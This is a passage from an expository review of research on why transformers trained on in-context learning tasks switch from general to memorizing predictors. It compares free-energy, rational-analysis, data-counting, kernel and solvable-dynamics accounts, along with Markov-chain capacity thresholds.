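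A larger M brings the two predictors' losses closer together. If the loss gap halves to 0.0005, the switch moves to about 527,000 samples, slightly more than twice as late. Doubling the LLC gap to 40 instead has the same effect, because the switch point depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

In this example the posterior changes abruptly. Near the crossover, every 1,000 samples shift the log-odds by about 0.9, so the probability of ridge falls from 99% to 1% within about 10,000 samples, or 4% of the training so far. Real networks change much more slowly. Some of the regression networks were still between ridge and dMMSE more than 100,000 steps after they began moving away from ridge.

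The numbers are also far from those of real training. At 1,024 sequences per step, 248,000 samples amount to only 242 steps, whereas the M = 128 network reached its lowest loss on new tasks after about 15 million sequences. For the crossover to occur there, the LLC gap would have to be about 900,000 times the loss gap, instead of 20,000 times. Carroll and colleagues make no such calculation and use the formula only to predict the direction of change with M and n.

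### Measuring complexity in trained networks

On the training tasks, the gap in loss between the ridge and dMMSE formulas shrank as M grew, and each network's loss at the end of training was close to that of the formula it resembled.

The LLC depends on a network's weights and not only on its outputs, so the ideal formulas don't have one. Carroll and colleagues could measure it only in trained networks. They took the finished low-M networks to represent dMMSE and the finished high-M networks to represent ridge, and estimated each LLC by noisy sampling around the trained weights:

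1. Start from the trained weights w*.
2. Take a small step that lowers the loss on a batch of 1,024 sequences, pull the weights slightly back towards w*, and add random noise. Repeat this 4,000 times.
3. Run eight such chains independently, discard the first 2,500 steps of each, and average the loss over the remaining steps.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by 30, a constant that also sets how strongly the loss, as against the noise, steers the weights.

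The estimate is higher the more the noise raises the loss, so it is low when many directions around w* leave the loss unchanged and high when the network needs precise values for many weights.

For small M, the LLC rose with M, and it passed the LLC of ridge at about the values of M where transience begins. The networks trained on many tasks had LLCs close to that of the network trained on unlimited tasks. So transience appears roughly where the formula predicts, once dMMSE has become more complex than ridge. This supports the formula because the LLC estimate does not use the loss on new tasks, which defines transience.

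Above M = 32, the LLC of the dMMSE-like networks unexpectedly stopped rising, although a network that computes dMMSE exactly has to store more vectors as M grows. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the trained networks may approximate dMMSE incompletely. The shrinking loss gap is enough to predict a delay in the switch even if the LLC is constant, but the growth in complexity remains unconfirmed over much of the range in which transience occurs. At high M the formula is even harder to test, because no network reaches dMMSE and so its LLC can't be estimated.

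The estimates also have technical weaknesses. The sampling chains had not fully converged for the finished networks at low M, which supply the values for dMMSE. The average loss within the chains drifted by less than 1% at 16 of 25 checkpoints and by less than 2% at 22. By another standard diagnostic, most chains were far from converged, but the researchers disregarded it because they judged it too sensitive to tiny trends. Three smaller networks gave qualitatively similar results, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one architecture.

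Tracking the LLC during training gives a more direct test. If dMMSE replaces a simpler ridge solution, the LLC should rise when the loss on new tasks starts to climb. At some of the smaller intermediate values of M, the LLC did spike at about that step. At larger intermediate values the spike was weak or absent, though the LLC still ended higher than in the network trained on unlimited tasks. A separate development may have hidden the spike, since the LLC fell late in training in every network. Earlier work on a similar regression transformer found that many weights collapse to zero during such a fall.

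### Predicting the network's output

Wurgaft and colleagues start from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behavior as the best response to a problem given the learner's limits. They leave the weights out altogether and treat the general and memorizing predictors as two competing hypotheses. After n training steps, they expect the network's prediction to be the average

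p × (memorizing prediction) + (1 − p) × (general prediction), with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η)).

Here p is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, and η is its log-odds against the general predictor:

η = γ·n^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the general predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. ΔK is the memorizing predictor's penalty for its extra complexity. The evidence term grows during training, while the penalty stays fixed.

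An ideal Bayesian learner would make full use of every sample, so its evidence would grow in proportion to n. A neural network's loss usually falls ever more slowly, approximately as L(n) = L(∞) + A/n^α. Wurgaft and colleagues add up the excess loss A/n^α over training, which gives a total proportional to n^(1−α). They divide this by the predictor's loss to get an effective number of samples, γ·n^(1−α). With α = 0.5, for example, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence. The derivation makes γ depend on the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with M, but the model treats γ as a constant.

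**The complexity term.** The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it. No general method can calculate it exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate an upper limit. They take the Python code for the predictor together with any stored numbers it needs, such as the table of training urns, and compress the bundle with four standard compression programs. The smallest result, in bits, is the estimate. The memorizing predictor's K grows with M because its table gets longer, while the general predictor needs no table. A preference for simplicity gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β), where β allows for the difference between writing a program and implementing it in a transformer. The penalty is then

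ΔK = ln 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β).

Only α, β and γ have to be fitted to the networks. Setting η to zero gives the time to transience, the amount of training at which the two predictors have equal weight:

n* = [ΔK / (γ·ΔL)]^(1/(1−α)).

Suppose that α = 0.5, ΔK = 10 and γ·ΔL = 0.1. The time to transience is then (10/0.1)² = 10,000 steps.

| Steps | Evidence term | η | Weight on the memorizing predictor |
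|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 8,100 | 9 | −1 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 12,100 | 11 | 1 | 73% |
| 22,500 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

If a larger M halves the loss gap, the time to transience rises from 10,000 to 40,000 steps. Doubling the penalty has the same effect. Increasing M both shrinks the loss gap and raises the penalty, and the exponent of 2 squares their combined effect.

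### How well the model fits

Wurgaft and colleagues trained small transformers with a 64-dimensional residual stream and one attention head per layer on urns, linear regression and a classification task. For each combination of setting, task dimension, context length and MLP width, they trained 11 networks with M from 4 to 4,096. The checkpoints from each combination form a map with n on one axis and M on the other, giving 72 maps. They fitted the three parameters to the networks' predictions on 80% of the points and held out the other 20% to check the fit. Fitting separate weights at every point, as Park and colleagues did, would often take more than 900 parameters per map.

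They also measured each network's position between the two predictors directly from its outputs. If d is the distance between two sets of predictions, the position is

½ × [1 + (d(network, general) − d(network, memorizing)) / d(general, memorizing)].

This quantity is 0 for a network that matches the general predictor and 1 for one that matches the memorizing predictor. The fit does not use it, so it is a separate check on p.

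| Setting | Match with the networks' predictions | Correlation of p with the measured position |
|---|---|---|
| Urns | rank correlation 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Linear regression | R² = 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement 0.92 | 0.98 |

These correlations, averaged over the maps, are high for a model with so few parameters, but they somewhat overstate how well it fits. Most points on a map lie close to one predictor or the other, so a model that puts the boundary in the right place will score highly even if it describes the change between predictors poorly. The held-out points also come from the same ranges of M and n as the fitted ones. Still, all three parameters are necessary. Without β, the penalty on complexity was much too severe, and without α, memorization came much too quickly.

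The model explains why a network moves from the general predictor to the memorizing one, but not how it first reaches the general predictor. At the start of training, neither predictor describes the network. In regression, for instance, it may give the same answer whatever the context. The researchers therefore calculated how well a blend of the two predictors could match the network at each checkpoint, and applied the model only after the remaining error had fallen close to its minimum. They chose the cutoff by hand, with a stricter value for regression.

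### Three predictions

For a fixed M, the model predicts that a network drifts towards the memorizing predictor more and more slowly as n grows, and that its position follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against n^(1−α). The urn networks followed such curves closely, but some of the curves leveled off before they reached the memorizing predictor, whereas the model predicts a complete switch after enough training.

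Near the boundary, a small change in M or n should produce a large change in behavior. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the second derivative of the networks' position, which measures how sharply the curve bends, was largest there. However, they calculated it from S-shaped curves already fitted to the measurements, and any such curve bends most on either side of its midpoint. The result therefore shows that the midpoints fall where the model predicts, but it is weak evidence that the change is abrupt.

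The model predicts that the time to transience, n*, grows faster than linearly with M. To test this on urns with eight kinds of ball, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks with M up to 128 for 100,000 steps, then extended training to 2 million steps for M = 256 and to 10 million for M = 512. The measured times did grow faster than linearly and agreed well with the predictions, except that the last two crossovers came later than predicted. The researchers attribute the delay to the falling learning rate they used in this experiment, and they think its effect wears off during long training.

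The faster-than-linear growth of n* is not directly comparable to the growth that Raventós and colleagues found in regression, where the step of closest approach to ridge grew more slowly than M. The network starts to move away from ridge at the step of closest approach, whereas n* is the step at which it is halfway between the two predictors. A network can start to leave early and still take a very long time to get halfway. The learning-rate schedules also differed.

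### Where the two accounts differ

Both accounts describe a tradeoff between the memorizing predictor's lower loss and its greater complexity, and in both the loss matters more as training continues. They differ in most of the details.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What competes | regions of weight space | two prediction formulas |
| Evidence from the loss gap | grows as n | grows as n^(1−α) |
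| Complexity penalty | grows as ln n | constant during training |
| Measure of complexity | LLC of a trained network | compressed size of code and stored numbers |
| Behavior during the change | no formula | weighted average of the two predictors |
| Fitted parameters | none, as the predictions are qualitative | three |

The different growth rates imply different switch times, which an experiment could measure. If the loss gap halves and the complexity gap stays the same, the free-energy formula puts the switch slightly more than twice as late. The sublinear model puts it 2^(1/(1−α)) times as late, or four times when α = 0.5. The slow drift of real networks favors the sublinear model, but its fitted α makes it easier to match to data than the free-energy formula, which has no adjustable parameters.

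Wurgaft and colleagues point out that the LLC depends on the architecture, so Carroll and colleagues cannot calculate it for the ideal predictors and can offer only a qualitative analysis. Wurgaft and colleagues still consider the two approaches complementary, because the geometry of weight space might explain why networks favor simple solutions, a preference their own model assumes.

### Training is not Bayesian inference

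A transformer trained by gradient descent has one set of weights at a time, which each batch changes slightly. It does not sample weights from a posterior or store probabilities for two hypotheses. A Bayesian posterior depends only on the prior and the data, so if training followed one, the learning-rate schedule should not affect the outcome.

Wurgaft and colleagues tried to prevent the early leveling-off by decaying the learning rate slowly, roughly as some sampling methods lower the temperature slowly to find the best solution more reliably. This brought some networks closer to the predicted curve. In regression, however, it worked with 500 steps of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, but failed with 5,000. Some networks still leveled off when trained for longer. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't account for this.

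Differences in learning speed could also explain why the general solution comes first, without any preference for simplicity. Carroll and colleagues cite Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy's simplified model of the classification task, in which the network learns to use the context faster than it learns to store the labels. Cagnetta and Christensen's Bayesian learner follows the same order with no preference for simplicity, and they conclude that transience is inevitable unless something regularizes the model. Seeing the general solution before the memorizing one therefore isn't enough to show that complexity is the cause.

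Carroll and colleagues propose that the loss and the LLC also influence gradient training, through some principle that nobody has yet worked out. They do not claim that gradient training is Bayesian. They reason that flat regions around a solution are known to affect the paths of dynamical systems, and gradient descent is one. They also list ways the formula could fail. It omits smaller terms, including the effect of the prior, that may matter when n is small. It predicts that ridge will eventually be replaced at every finite M, but this did not happen in their networks above the diversity threshold. And with only the two main terms, it can't explain grokking, where complexity falls but the loss stays the same.

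Wurgaft and colleagues intend their model as an account of what a sensible learner would do, not of how gradient descent does it, and argue that its predictive power supports this abstraction. That is a good reason to use the model for prediction but a weaker reason to believe that complexity sets the timing, because another process that produced S-shaped curves with a similar boundary would fit the data equally well.

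### What counts as complexity

The compressed size of a program is a practical measure because researchers can calculate it without training a network. But a program that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to learn, and vice versa. The calculation also leaves out the complexity of the library operations that the code calls, some of which may be much easier for a transformer than others.

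This caused the model to fail in the three classification experiments with 16-dimensional inputs. When M was small, the networks stored the items' labels instead of copying a label from the context, which suggests that storing a few items is much easier for a transformer than copying. But the two predictors' compressed programs were about the same size and their losses were close, so nothing in the model favored memorizing. To correct this, Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the general predictor's code by five in those three experiments. The model still gave too little weight to memorization at some small values of M.

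The exponent β corrects for part of the mismatch between programs and networks. For example, its fitted value falls as the MLP layers get wider, which Wurgaft and colleagues interpret as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger networks. But β only rescales the program sizes, so it can't correct for one program being much harder for a network to learn than another of the same size. They call this simple relation between program and network complexity a crucial limitation, and suggest replacing it with a measure of how many effective parameters a network uses, such as the LLC. That would raise the same difficulty Carroll and colleagues faced, because measuring the LLC of a solution requires a network that has already learned it.

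### Two predictors on familiar tasks

The model of Wurgaft and colleagues works in settings where two predictors describe most of the network's behavior. They suggest extending it to the four Markov chain algorithms by also tracking whether the network uses unigram or bigram statistics. Complexity may be an obstacle here too. Programs for unigram and bigram inference both count and add one, so their compressed sizes would probably be similar. Since bigram inference also has lower loss on training chains, a model based on program size would give little reason to expect unigram inference first, though most of the networks learned it first.

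The fits also use only sequences from the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues call extending the model to new tasks an important next step. For transience, this is the most important test, because a small error in p that does not show up in the fit could produce a large error on new tasks. The mixture weights that Park and colleagues fitted to training chains slightly overestimated the loss on new chains, possibly because a network relies less on its stored tasks when the context is unfamiliar. In the model of Wurgaft and colleagues, p depends only on M and the amount of training, so it cannot change with the context.

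## How much data each solution needs

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues predicts when a network will switch to the memorizing predictor, but only after they fit three parameters to trained networks. Cagnetta and Christensen instead use only the data to work out when each predictor becomes learnable, by counting the values a learner has to estimate for it. They study the urn task, which they call a random topic model, with a fixed corpus of n documents.

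### The cost of learning the urns

The memorizing predictor needs the proportions of every training urn. The S proportions in an urn sum to one, so each urn has S − 1 free parameters, and M urns have M(S − 1). Cagnetta and Christensen study how well their ideal Bayesian learner, which has to infer the urns from the corpus, predicts after reading n documents of length L. Its excess loss is its loss on fresh documents from the training urns minus the memorizing predictor's loss on them.

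The derivation uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces the uncertainty about another.

1. At each position in a new document, the excess loss equals the mutual information between the urns and the next draw, given the corpus and the context. A learner that already knew the urns would learn nothing about them from the draw, and it would have no excess loss.
2. Summed over all positions, the excess loss on the new document equals the information about the urns that this document would add to the corpus.
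3. For large n, the information that n documents give about the urns grows as ½M(S − 1) ln n. This is a standard result for smooth statistical models. The uncertainty in each number shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so each number contributes ½ ln n.
4. Going from n to n + 1 documents raises ln n by about 1/n. The excess loss on a whole document is therefore about M(S − 1)/(2n), and the average per draw is

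excess loss ≈ M(S − 1) / (2nL).

The corpus contains nL draws, so the excess loss is one half divided by the number of draws per unknown parameter. With ten draws per parameter, the excess loss is 0.05 nats for any M, S and L.

A quicker derivation of the formula above assumes that each document is labeled with its urn. The learner can then pool the documents from each urn, which gives it about nL/M draws per urn, and apply the add-one rule to them. After t draws that rule has an excess of about (S − 1)/(2t), and setting t = nL/M gives the formula. Missing labels therefore add almost nothing to the excess, as long as the documents are long enough to reveal which urn they came from.

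The formula also requires that no other set of urns could produce the same documents. Longer documents guarantee this for more urns. With 32 kinds of ball, five draws per document are enough for up to 528 urns.

With S = 32, M = 512 and L = 128, the urns contain 512 × 31 = 15,872 unknown numbers. Dividing by 2L = 256 gives an excess loss of about 62/n after n documents. Reducing this to 0.05 nats takes about 1,240 documents, or only two or three per urn. With 1,024 urns, the excess loss is 124/n, so reaching 0.05 nats takes 2,480 documents.

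The formula 62/n can't be right for a small corpus. In this example, the add-one rule, which uses no corpus, has a loss about 0.13 nats above the memorizing predictor's on the training urns. The ideal learner can always use that rule, so its average excess loss never exceeds 0.13 nats, but the formula gives a higher value for any corpus of fewer than about 480 documents. By 1,240 documents, the ideal learner has closed about 60% of the gap between the two predictors.

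### The cost of learning to count

Apart from the final rescaling, the add-one rule is a linear function of the counts. A learner that knows only that some linear rule of this type works has to find an S × S table of how much each ball of kind b in the context should raise the prediction for kind a, plus one constant for each kind. In the correct table, the diagonal entries are one and the rest are zero.

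The table and the constants have S² + S − 1 free numbers, or 1,055 in the example. By the same rule of half a nat per free number, divided by the number of draws, the learner's excess loss over the add-one rule is about S²/(2nL), or 4/n. The excess doesn't depend on M, because every document is evidence about the same table, whichever urn it came from.

| Documents | Excess in learning the counting rule | Excess in learning 512 urns | Excess in learning 1,024 urns |
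|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.24 | – | – |
| 80 | 0.05 | – | – |
| 1,240 | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 2,480 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.05 |

Losses are in nats. The first loss column is relative to the add-one rule, and the other two are relative to the memorizing predictor. Dashes mark corpora too small for the formula.

One calculation assumes an ideal learner that has the add-one rule from the start, and the other assumes a learner that has to discover it. A transformer is more like the latter, since it starts with an unrelated random vector for each kind of ball and nothing in its initial weights links a ball in the context to the same ball in the prediction. But a learner that treated all kinds alike from the start would have only a few numbers to find. The S² count therefore depends on an assumption about how networks learn, and Cagnetta and Christensen acknowledge that they haven't proved that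 the count applies to a transformer.

### When a general phase opens

A network can lower its loss by learning the counting rule once the estimation error S²/(2nL) is smaller than the rule's gain over giving every kind a probability of 1/S. Call this gain G. In the example G is 0.23 nats, averaged over the document, and the rule starts to pay after about 17 documents. In general, the counting rule needs about

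n = S²/(2LG)

documents. Cagnetta and Christensen place the start of memorization at about one draw per unknown number, or n = MS/L documents. The general predictor comes first only if the first number is smaller than the second, and this simplifies to

M > S/(2G).

For S = 32 and L = 128, the threshold is about 70 urns. With 512 urns, the general phase would run from about document 17 to about document 128. With 16 urns, four documents supply one draw per number, so learning the counting rule first would give a network no advantage.

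Document length affects the threshold only through G. In very long documents, G approaches 0.41 nats for S = 32, which lowers the threshold to about 39 urns. In documents much shorter than S draws, few kinds of ball appear twice, so counting helps little and the threshold grows roughly as S²/L.

These figures are rough because the start and end of the phase are defined by different criteria. At one draw per number, the formula for the urns gives an excess of half a nat, which is more than any predictor could gain over guessing uniformly. If the phase instead ended when memorizing starts to beat the add-one rule, it would end nearer to 500 documents than 128 in the example. Cagnetta and Christensen therefore require M to be much larger than S/(2G).

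This threshold marks where a general phase first becomes possible. The diversity threshold applies at the end of training, and in this theory it depends on the size of the corpus. A corpus of n documents runs out before memorization starts if M is greater than about nL/S. With the example's 10,000 documents, that means more than 40,000 urns, and with eight times as many documents, the number would be eight times as high. Raventós and colleagues gave their regression networks eight times as much data and saw no change in the threshold, so a shortage of data can't have set it in their experiments.

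### Testing the theory on transformers

Cagnetta and Christensen trained transformers with one attention head and one MLP layer, and no position embeddings, since the order of the draws doesn't matter. The networks had between about 50,000 and 3 million weights. The main comparison covered twelve combinations of S and M with documents of 128 draws, and further runs used documents of 64 to 512 draws. Each point on a learning curve is the average of four runs, each with its own urns, corpus and starting weights. For each setting and corpus size, they searched over width, batch size, learning rate and number of passes through the corpus, and kept whichever combination gave the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training urns.

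The loss is rescaled so that 1 is the loss from guessing uniformly and 0 is the loss of the memorizing predictor. The curves for different S and M are widely spread when plotted against n, but they fall on a single curve when plotted against nL/(MS), which is roughly the number of draws per unknown number. The loss declines in inverse proportion to this ratio, as the theory predicts. In a separate test with S = 128 and M = 16, documents of 128, 256 and 512 draws also gave the same curve. The rise in loss on new urns also lines up when plotted against this ratio.

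The loss on new urns starts to fall at a corpus size n that doesn't depend on M, and the early parts of the curves for different S, M and L coincide when n is divided by S²/(LG). This is good evidence for the S² count, the less certain half of the theory.

Neither rescaling involves a fitted constant, so this is a stricter test than fitting a boundary to each map of results. But it mainly tests how the amount of data scales, because transformers that needed three times as many documents as the ideal learner in every setting would still fall on one curve with the right slope. The curves also show only the best networks the researchers found in their search over settings, and a network with a fixed architecture and learning rate might do worse.

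Cagnetta and Christensen also analyzed spectral methods, an older way to recover hidden topics. These methods start from a table of how often each pair of symbols occurs in the same document. When M is at most S, the urns determine a set of directions in this table, and a direction can be detected once its strength exceeds the sampling noise. The weak directions have a strength of order 1/(MS), and n pairs of draws leave noise of order 1/√(nS), so detecting them takes on the order of M²S pairs. For M between S and S(S + 1)/2, the method needs about M²S² groups of four draws instead of pairs.

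Doubling the number of urns thus quadruples the data that spectral methods need, but only doubles it for the ideal learner and the transformers. Only the growth with M can be compared, because the spectral analysis counts separate pairs or groups of four draws, while the other analysis counts whole documents. The difference in growth suggests that the transformers use more information from each document than its pair frequencies.

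### What a fixed corpus changes

A network trained without fresh sequences reads the same n documents many times and can overfit them. Cagnetta and Christensen therefore kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on fresh documents from the training urns. The rise in loss on new urns for large corpora appears at that checkpoint.

The rise disappears if one instead uses each run's checkpoint with the lowest loss on new urns. So even with a corpus large enough for memorization, the networks did well on new urns at some point during training, but no longer did by the checkpoint that was best for the training urns. This looks like the transience seen with fresh sequences, although Cagnetta and Christensen leave the course of training to later work.

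A data requirement is also only a minimum, and it is a poor guide to how long training will take. If the same counting applies to Markov chains, ten transitions per unknown number would bring an ideal learner within 0.05 nats of the memorizing predictor. At M = 2,048, Park and colleagues trained their network on about 7 billion transitions, or some 38,000 per unknown number, yet bigram retrieval had not noticeably appeared. When training uses fresh sequences, data are plentiful almost from the beginning, so the delay must come from the optimizer or the network. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory applies most directly when the size of the corpus limits learning.

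### Data per class

Work on classification has already compared how much data each solution needs. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a model with two parts. One part stores a label distribution for each input and does not use the context. The other uses only the context, averaging its labels with more weight on labels whose inputs resemble the query. For each input, a gate selects the part with the lower expected error.

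The error of the stored labels falls as data accumulate. With C classes and N training examples of a given input, the excess loss is at most about (C − 1)/2 × ln N/N, which resembles the urn formula applied to a single urn. The error of the context-based part has a floor that more training can't remove, because this part always gives some weight to context examples with the wrong label. In one of the settings studied, with ten classes and eight context examples, the floor is at least 0.13 nats if four of the examples have the wrong label. The error of the stored labels drops below that after about 200 examples of the same input.

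Two-layer transformers were trained on five common and five rare classes, using between 64 and about a million training sequences. As the data grew, the networks stopped using the context, sooner for the common classes than for the rare ones. For a while, they used stored labels for common classes and the context for rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, they kept using the context for longer. They never stopped using it when the inputs were so noisy that stored labels couldn't become as accurate as the context.

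This account depends on the amount of data per class, just as the urn theory depends on the number of draws per urn, nL/M. The gate adds a prediction that the urn theory doesn't make, because the urn theory treats every urn as equally common. When the stored labels and the context can both give perfect answers, as in the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the gate model doesn't determine which the network will use. Chan and colleagues found that the use of context persisted in one such case and partly faded in another.

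### Regression without learned features

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, also follow the two solutions for regression as the training set grows. They replace the transformer with kernel regression, which compares a new context with every training context using a fixed similarity measure and combines the training targets accordingly. Kernel regression learns low-degree polynomials of its input from little data and needs more data to learn higher-degree ones, where the degree is the number of input values multiplied together in one term.

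With few training contexts, the method learns only the average of the training tasks. With more, it learns terms of degree three, which multiply an example's input, its target and the new input, and are enough for an approximate version of ridge regression. Terms of higher degree then move the estimate towards the nearest training task, and the method approaches dMMSE. In a test with 16 tasks in five dimensions and seven examples per context, the error on training tasks fell throughout, while the error on new tasks was lowest at the end of the degree-three stage.

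In this account, the general solution is an unfinished version of the memorizing one, so the theory doesn't need to assume a separate preference for the general solution. The theory matched experiments with up to 50,000 training contexts, but its curves extend to 10¹², far more than anyone could test. Sixteen tasks in five dimensions can be described with only 80 numbers, so an ideal learner would need far fewer than 10¹² contexts. The order of the stages may therefore carry over to transformers more reliably than the amount of data each stage requires.

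Turnbull and Simon found a related effect in transformers. The high-degree terms depend on statistics of the training tasks beyond their mean and covariance. When the researchers removed these statistics while keeping the number of tasks M fixed, the networks memorized much later. They conclude that generalization depends more on how closely the training tasks resemble a Gaussian distribution than on how many tasks there are. In ordinary experiments the two increase together, because a larger random sample from a Gaussian has statistics closer to the Gaussian's.

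### A solvable model of training

None of these theories gives the loss at each step of training. Bai and Huang (2026) calculate it exactly in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, but for a much simpler network, a single layer of linear attention with one head. They merge the matrices that produce the matching scores into one and keep the matrix that determines what information attention passes on fixed. The targets have no noise, and each task appears in only one sequence, so M equals the number of training sequences.

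As in the model of Lu and colleagues, the prediction is a linear function of d(d + 1) weights, so the loss, including a small weight decay, is a quadratic function of them. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights separate into independent combinations. Each approaches its final value exponentially, at a rate that increases with the curvature of the loss along it. Only the weight decay affects combinations that the training data do not constrain.

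Bai and Huang applied the solution to d = 10 and contexts of 100 examples, which gives 110 weights. With 10 training tasks, the training loss fell nearly to zero, but the test loss on new tasks rose. Because the weights start at zero, the network at first predicts zero for everything, and training made its predictions on new tasks worse than predicting zero. With 100 training tasks, the test loss fell throughout. Simulations of gradient descent agreed with the exact solution in both cases.

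Ten sequences can determine at most 10 combinations of the 110 weights, so the network can fit them without finding a rule that works on other sequences. Because each task comes with one sequence, the experiment can't distinguish memorizing tasks from memorizing sequences.

The test loss doesn't fall and then rise in either case. Linear attention can't represent the memorizing predictor, so the exact solution describes how a network with too few sequences fails to generalize, not how a network loses a general solution it already had.

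## Whether the general solution can last

A network above the diversity threshold still uses the general predictor when training ends, although switching to the memorizing one would lower its training loss. Existing experiments don't show whether something prevents the switch or whether it only takes longer than anyone has trained.

### An upper threshold for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues distinguish two thresholds for the number of Markov chains. Above the lower one, about 94 chains in their network, bigram inference forms before memorization can prevent it. Above the upper one, M₂*, which they estimate at about 7,000 chains, they argue that bigram retrieval would never replace bigram inference. They call this a hypothesis because the training loss keeps falling slowly, so a network that has not switched to retrieval may still do so.

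Since nobody can train a network forever, they measured how long the general phase lasts at smaller M. They started counting at the sharp drop in loss when bigram inference appears. They stopped when the training loss first fell below that of the ideal bigram inference predictor, which a network cannot achieve without memorizing. For each M they took the median over four random seeds. Apart from an offset, the durations fitted

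duration ∝ 1 / (M₂* − M)², with M₂* ≈ 7,000.

The distance to the threshold is 2,000 chains at M = 5,000 and 1,000 at M = 6,000, so the general phase should last four times as long at M = 6,000. The table compares this formula with a law that has no threshold, in which the duration grows as M². Both columns leave out the offset and give the duration relative to M = 1,000.

| M | Duration with a threshold at 7,000 | Duration growing as M² |
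|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 16 |
| 5,000 | 9 | 25 |
| 6,000 | 36 | 36 |
| 6,500 | 144 | 42 |
| 7,000 | infinite | 49 |

The evidence for a threshold is that the durations grow ever more steeply as M approaches 7,000. The most informative runs also take the most compute, since a run at M = 6,500 would need 16 times as many steps as one at 5,000. The exponent, scale, offset and threshold M₂* are all estimated from the same durations, so 7,000 is only approximate.

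As a second test, Gibson and colleagues counted how many chains each network had memorized. For each training chain, they subtracted the loss of ideal bigram inference from the network's average loss on the same sequences. A negative score means the network predicts the chain better than transition counts allow. Some scores are slightly negative by chance, so the researchers also scored three networks trained on unlimited chains, which had nothing to memorize. Those scores varied by about 0.001 nats, so a chain counted as memorized only if its score was below −0.001.

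The share of memorized chains rose along an S-shaped curve during training, and the researchers estimated where each curve would level off. With more than about 256 chains, the networks could memorize only some of them. The estimated final share fell along a straight line that would reach zero at about 5,000 chains.

Gibson and colleagues consider this consistent with the first estimate, but it requires extrapolating first to the end of training and then to larger M. The two estimates also disagree between 5,000 and 7,000 chains, where the durations imply that a network eventually starts to memorize and the straight line implies that it memorizes nothing.

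A simple storage limit would also not make the memorized share fall in a straight line to zero. A network with room for exactly 1,000 chains could memorize half of 2,000 chains, a quarter of 4,000 and an eighth of 8,000, so the share would never reach zero. For it to reach zero, a large M would have to stop the network from storing even the chains it has room for.

One possible reason is that each chain contributes less to the training loss as M grows. If memorizing a chain lowers the loss on its sequences by 0.2 nats, memorizing one chain out of 100 lowers the average training loss by 0.002 nats, but memorizing one out of 7,000 lowers it by only about 0.00003. So small a reduction could make memorization very slow without making it impossible. The share of memorized chains might then shrink gradually as M grows, with no sharp threshold.

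### How much the memorizing circuit can hold

Gibson and colleagues attribute M₂* to the circuit for bigram retrieval. The circuit encodes each transition in the context and averages these encodings into a single task vector. A second MLP layer then combines the task vector with the current state to produce the next-state probabilities.

To find out how many chains such a circuit can hold, they built a small network that performs only these steps. Its first MLP receives each pair of neighboring states directly, and a plain average replaces attention, so the network can't form an induction head, the circuit that the full transformer uses for bigram inference. For each design, they searched for the largest M at which the training loss still fell below that of ideal bigram inference.

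Making the first MLP deeper barely changed this limit, but giving the second MLP two hidden layers instead of one raised it from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000. The limit also grew roughly exponentially with the dimension of the task vector, up to about 100 dimensions, the number of entries in a ten-state transition matrix. The bottleneck is therefore mainly in the decoder, which turns a task vector into transition probabilities.

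This result shows which part of the circuit matters, but it does not confirm the figure of 7,000. Each MLP in the full transformer has one hidden layer, and the small network with a decoder of that depth could hold only about 100 chains. The full transformer may hold more because it can divide the decoding between its two MLP layers. The search also stopped each run after 400,000 steps, so a network that failed may have reached its capacity or may only have been learning slowly.

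A capacity limit is still plausible given the number of weights. By the dimensions that Gibson and colleagues report, the full transformer has about 91,000 weights, while 7,000 ten-state chains have 630,000 independent transition probabilities, or about seven per weight. The chains are random, so they share little structure that the network could use to store them more compactly. Even rough stored copies can be useful, because bigram inference is also imprecise. After 256 states, each state has appeared only about 25 times, which adds about 0.18 nats to the loss of bigram inference by the approximation used earlier.

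Gibson and colleagues calculated the loss of each ideal predictor on the training chains and found that the losses of bigram retrieval and bigram inference were both fairly stable over a broad range of M. A network that could compute bigram retrieval exactly would therefore gain nearly as much from it at large M as at small M, so a shrinking benefit can't explain the threshold. The limit, if there is one, must come from the network or its training.

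### The case for delay

Wurgaft and colleagues found signs of memorization even at high M. Their networks trained on the urn task moved slowly towards the memorizing predictor, along the same kind of S-shaped curve as at lower M. They contrast this with Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the diversity threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general predictor.

The two findings may be compatible, because Raventós and colleagues measured a network's distance from ridge regression, the general predictor, while Wurgaft and colleagues measured its position between the general predictor and the memorizing one. A network's output can differ from the general predictor both because it has shifted towards the memorizing predictor and because it has an error unrelated to either.

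| | Shift towards memorizing predictor | Squared size of unrelated error | Squared distance from general predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 1% | 0.09 | 0.090 |
| Later in training | 5% | 0.01 | 0.0125 |

The network has moved much closer to the general predictor because its unrelated error has shrunk. It has also moved from 1% to 5% of the way towards the memorizing predictor. Networks like this one could be described as moving towards either predictor, and only much longer training would show whether the shift towards memorizing continues.

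In the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, the time to transience is finite at every finite M, but it grows without bound as the training losses of the two predictors converge. They note that it can approach infinity when there are so many tasks that the two predictors give similar outputs, and the general solution would then persist however long training lasted. At that point, though, switching would hardly change the network's predictions on new tasks. By contrast, the fit by Gibson and colleagues gives an infinite time at a particular finite M, where the two ideal predictors still differ substantially.

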